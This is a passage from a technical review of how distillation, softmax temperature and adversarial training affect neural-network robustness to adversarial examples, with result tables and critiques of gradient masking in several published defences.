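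The softmax in these models is not saturated. With ten classes and outputs limited to between −1 and 1, no class can get a probability above 0.45. With the sigmoid, which limits outputs to between 0 and 1, the maximum is 0.23. An evaluator who looked only for extreme confidence would therefore miss the masking.

The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10. The first four attacks could change each pixel by at most 6/255, and the other two could change the image by an $L_2$ distance of at most 1.596. BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats FGSM in small steps.

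| Attack | Ordinary (%) | Distilled (%) | Sigmoid (%) | Tanh (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 80.58 | 13.85 | 4.04 | 1.70 |
| BIM | 96.75 | 15.11 | 3.07 | 1.14 |
| Targeted FGSM | 25.41 | 25.58 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Targeted BIM | 68.16 | 73.07 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100 | 100 | 3.08 | 1.75 |
| DeepFool | 99.98 | 100 | 2.17 | 0.89 |

These results contain two of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. One-step FGSM succeeded more often than iterative BIM on both new models. Raising the perturbation limit also made almost no difference. When Tuna and colleagues doubled it from 3/255 to 6/255, FGSM's success rate on the sigmoid model went from 4.07% to 4.04%.

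Carlini and Wagner's attack normally avoids saturation by using the logits. Tuna and colleagues ran it through Foolbox, an attack library, on the full model, so the attack most likely differentiated the tanh or sigmoid outputs instead of the logits before them. The zero gradient is enough to explain DeepFool's failure, though they attributed it to the added non-linearity.

Tuna and colleagues reported no attack on the logits before the added function. Both functions are strictly increasing, so removing them leaves the predicted class unchanged, except where rounding creates a tie. An attacker could therefore craft examples on a copy without the function and check them on the original. They also reported no transfer attack and no gradient-free attack, although they named two suitable gradient-free attacks, Square Attack and HopSkipJump, and noted that Square Attack can break defences that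 mask gradients.

The defence uses neither soft labels nor adversarial training. Its results show that a high temperature combined with a squeezing function stops attacks that differentiate through that function. They are not evidence that the class boundary has moved.

### High training temperatures without distillation

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained single networks at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and tested them at temperature 1. On CIFAR-10, 20 steps of PGD with changes of up to 8/255 reduced the accuracy of a network trained at temperature 1 to 0%. A network trained at temperature 100 had 94.29% accuracy under the same attack, almost the same as its 95.05% on unaltered images.

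A distilled network saturates because it is trained at a high temperature and attacked at temperature 1. This contradicts Xuan and colleagues' argument that computing the attack at temperature 1 leaves its gradients undiminished. A version of Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced the same network's accuracy to 37.32%. That figure is probably still too high, because the attack left the ordinary network with 19.19% accuracy, while PGD reduced it to zero.

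Xuan and colleagues conceded that their networks do not resist targeted attacks. They also excluded the scale-free loss in AutoAttack from their claim because it targets the highest-scoring wrong class, so the claim is limited to one type of attack and does not establish robustness in general.

Text classifiers provide better evidence that temperature has a real effect. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) began by showing that temperature can easily make a model look more robust than it is. They attacked a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative with TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones. Accuracy under attack was 17.8%. Lowering the temperature after training raised it to 54.4%, although the model's prediction for any given text did not change.

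They then removed the effect by choosing the temperature that gave the lowest loss on a separate set of labelled reviews. They crafted adversarial examples on a copy of the model at that temperature and tested them on the original model, whose accuracy fell back to 17.8%. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's repair of July 2016, this method works even if the attacker doesn't know the training temperature.

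Raina and colleagues also trained models at $T = 200$ and applied the same correction before attacking them. Accuracy under TextFooler was 26.8%, compared with 18.8% for a model trained at temperature 1. Under DeepWordBug, which alters individual characters, it was 35.2%, compared with 21.1%. Accuracy without an attack fell by about one percentage point.

Raina and colleagues therefore still found some of the benefit after correcting the overall scale of the logits, without using soft labels or adversarial training. They suggested that a high temperature pushes the logits apart and so increases the distance to the class boundary. But larger logit margins do not help if the logits also respond more strongly to the input. A single temperature for the whole model may also leave some inputs saturated. The result may not carry over to images, because Carlini and Wagner found no relation between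 training temperature and the distance to adversarial examples on MNIST.

### Adversarial training with soft labels

Adversarial training changes the objective of training itself. For each image, the training algorithm looks for the change $\delta$ within the limit $\epsilon$ that most increases the loss, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the altered image:

$$\min_\theta\; E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \mathrm{loss}(x+\delta, y;\theta)\Big]$$

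Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so an attack such as PGD approximates it. A widely used variant, TRADES, adds the ordinary loss on the original image to a constant $\lambda$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the network's outputs for the original and altered images. Both methods penalise a network for having adversarial examples within the limit, so they can move the class boundary away from the training images.

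Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, combined this with soft labels in a method called Low-Temperature Distillation. They first train a teacher in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples. The teacher's logits, divided by a fairly low temperature $\tau$, give soft labels $p^{\tau}(x)$. The student, which has the same architecture, then minimises

$$\mathrm{loss}\big(x, p^{\tau}(x)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(x, x')$$

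where the second term compares the student's outputs for the image $x$ and an adversarial example $x'$ crafted on the student. Chen and Lee argued that many photographs are ambiguous or contain several objects, so a hard label describes them badly.

They expected no masking because the temperature applies only to the teacher's labels. The student uses the same temperature in training and in use, so the inputs to its softmax do not become many times larger after training. Soft labels also discourage saturation. A student at temperature 1 needs a logit margin of only 6.8 to match a label that gives 0.99 to one class and splits the rest evenly among nine others.

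Chen and Lee trained students on CIFAR-10 using TRADES and labels from teachers at different temperatures, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. They evaluated the method with AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES with hard labels | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Teacher at $\tau = 1$ | 84.51 | 54.38 |
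| Teacher at $\tau = 5$ | 86.20 | 55.09 |
| Teacher at $\tau = 10$ | 84.72 | 53.56 |
| Teacher at $\tau = 12$ | 77.45 | 43.85 |
| Teacher at $\tau = 15$ | 94.72 | 0.00 |
| Teacher at $\tau = 20$ | 94.39 | 0.00 |

At the best temperature, soft labels added two percentage points. This may overstate their effect, because the gain was already 1.3 points at $\tau = 1$, where a confident teacher's labels are almost hard. The TRADES figure also appears to come from a public leaderboard, so differences in the training schedule could explain part of the gain. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, Chen and Lee reported 42.08%, compared with 38.14% for the best leaderboard entry with the same architecture.

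The last two rows of the table contradict the claim that a fixed student temperature prevents masking. At $\tau = 15$ and above, the students resisted the attack used in training almost 100% of the time, yet AutoAttack fooled them on every image. Chen and Lee themselves identified this as gradient masking. The students' high accuracy on unaltered images suggests that adversarial training had in effect stopped working, because the training attack no longer found examples for the students to learn from.

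Very flat labels also weaken the adversarial term. If a ten-class network gives its top class a probability of 0.9 and the others equal shares, switching the top class produces a divergence of 3.9. With a top probability of 0.14, the same switch produces a divergence of only 0.017. This cannot be the whole explanation, because flat labels reduce the penalty for a change of class but do not stop the training attack from finding one.

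The evidence for Low-Temperature Distillation at moderate temperatures is still much stronger than the evidence for the 2022 defence. AutoAttack exposed the failed versions, and the student is an ordinary network with no added component for an attacker to work around. However, Chen and Lee reported no separate transfer test.

### Robust teachers

Most recent work uses an adversarially trained teacher, usually to make a small network more robust than it would become on its own. In *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make two altered versions of each training image, one that is difficult for the student and one on which the teacher is at least as confident in the correct class as on the original. They then train the student to match its output on the difficult version to the teacher's outputs on both versions.

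They also retrained the earlier methods themselves, which makes the comparison fairer than one that uses leaderboard figures. The table shows results for the same small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. Squeeze training is a form of adversarial training that uses both high-loss and low-loss altered images.

| Training of the small network | Teacher | No attack (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
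|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.28 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None | 82.50 | 51.53 | 48.04 |
| TRADES | None | 82.78 | 50.83 | 47.63 |
| Squeeze training | None | 83.43 | 53.72 | 50.01 |
| Early robust distillation (ARD, 2020) | Robust | 83.29 | 53.65 | 50.01 |
| Li and colleagues' method | Robust | 82.96 | 56.47 | 52.46 |

Adversarial training accounts for about 48 of the 52 percentage points. A robust teacher adds at most 4.4, and squeeze training gains two of those points without a teacher. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) also describes adversarial training as the source of the robustness and distillation as the way to pass it on to the student.

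Li and colleagues did not test separately for masking, but their results show little sign of it. AutoAttack lowered their student's accuracy by 4.0 points more than PGD did, similar to the 3.5 points for plain adversarial training. Attacks transferred from three other robust networks left accuracy at 66% to 67%, well above the 56.47% under white-box PGD, as expected if gradients are not masked. Their lead of 0.44 points over the next-best method is less certain, because they report one figure per method and no spread across training runs.

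A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) compares many teachers by the AutoAttack accuracy of their ResNet-18 students, averaged over six distillation methods. Depending on the teacher, this average ranged from more than three points below a TRADES baseline of 46.46% to more than three points above it.

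Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, traced such failures to training images that a small network cannot learn to classify robustly. All 60 of their robustly trained ResNet-18 models failed on the same 5,217 images, while models with a much larger architecture all failed on 1,559. They proved that, in a simplified two-layer network, a teacher that labels such images confidently makes the student memorise noise, which eventually outweighs the robust features it has learned. A teacher that is uncertain about these images prevents this. Their experiments on real images supported this, and they recommend choosing a teacher by how uncertain it is on the images the student cannot learn.
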